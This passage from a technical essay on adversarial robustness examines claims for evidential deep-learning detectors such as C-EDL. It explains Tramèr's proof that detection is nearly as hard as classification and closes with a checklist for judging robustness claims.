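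In the clothing example from Barker and colleagues, standard EDL's evidence rises as the attack gets stronger, while C-EDL's stays low. An attack on the underlying network alone would produce this pattern. If the attack were optimised against the whole C-EDL procedure, it should raise C-EDL's evidence too, unless the defence is very good or the optimisation failed.

The pattern doesn't prove which kind of attack was used. Until the code or a new experiment settles this, the cautious reading of C-EDL's low coverage is that C-EDL resists attacks on the underlying network. On that reading, the reduction of up to 90% that Barker and colleagues report can't be used to estimate what an informed attacker could achieve.

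The missing test isn't especially hard to run. The formula for C has a usable slope almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient attacks apply to it. The copies are random, so the attack should average over many draws. EDL++, the averaging-only version, needs the same test. If an informed attacker defeats both equally often, the conflict term adds no security.

Two gradient problems in evidential networks can make a failed attack look like a strong defence. Sensoy's output layer sets negative values to zero, so when a class's raw output is negative, the gradient of its evidence is zero and gives an attack no direction for raising it. The tester should use the raw outputs instead. The second problem is that κ computed from many features rounds to exactly 1 and becomes flat, while the weight of conflict still has a nonzero gradient.

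### Detection is almost as hard as classification

Without running an attack, one can still check whether a claim is plausible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a good enough detector could be turned into a robust classifier. Here, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image up to distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and rejects or correctly classifies each altered version within ε.

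From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it doesn't reject, use its answer.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and use the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original lies within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the input, and so within ε of the original. The detector is robust up to ε, so its answer for that image is correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, so a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

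The proof also works in reverse. A classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2. If an altered image at distance ε gets a wrong label, the point halfway to the original still gets the right one, so the detector rejects the altered image. But it also rejects clean images near a decision boundary. If EV-AT's reported 55.4% at 8/255 is correct, the resulting detector would be robust up to 16/255 but would correctly classify only 55.4% of clean images, compared with 88.2% for EV-AT itself.

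Builders can use this result to compare a detector's reported robustness with that of known classifiers. Suppose someone reports that a conflict detector for CIFAR-10 is robust on 90% of images up to 8/255. If that is true, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy up to 4/255 exists, but the best that Tramèr could find without extra training data was about 79%. He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, though none of those papers claimed such a breakthrough.

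Searching every image within ε/2 would take too much computation for a deep network, so the classifier is only theoretical, and a practical detector might succeed where a practical classifier can't. Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. His argument gives reasonable grounds to doubt the 12 claims but doesn't prove them false.

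The theorem also covers only altered versions of images that have a correct label. It doesn't apply to a letter disguised as a digit, so it can't be used to check C-EDL's figures if the attacks behind them started from shifted images. Rejecting an altered image always counts as a success in the theorem, so it doesn't cover an attacker who wants correct answers to be rejected.

### A checklist for robustness claims

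- Did the attacks start from ordinary inputs, shifted inputs or both? Each needs its own results.
- Are there separate results for changing the label, getting a wrong answer accepted and getting a right answer refused?
- Did the attack optimise against the score that triggers abstention, through every sensor, copy or dropout sample that the detector uses?
- If the detector is random, did the attack average over its randomness, and can an attacker try again? A 2% chance of acceptance per attempt becomes 64% over 50 independent attempts.
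- Does the detector fail when the attacker may change the image without limit? It should, because the attacker could then substitute a genuine picture of another class. If it doesn't fail, the attack is broken.
- Did the tester check for zero slopes, and try raw outputs and the weight of conflict in place of evidence and κ?
- Did a plain confidence score from the same network, and averaging without a conflict term, face an equally well-informed attacker at the same ordinary coverage?
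- How many attacked inputs did the system accept and get wrong, as opposed to merely accept?
- For ordinary inputs with known labels, how does the claim compare with the best known classifier at half the attack size?
- If the claim rests on a certificate, what share of ordinary inputs and what share of bad inputs received a certified decision that was also correct?
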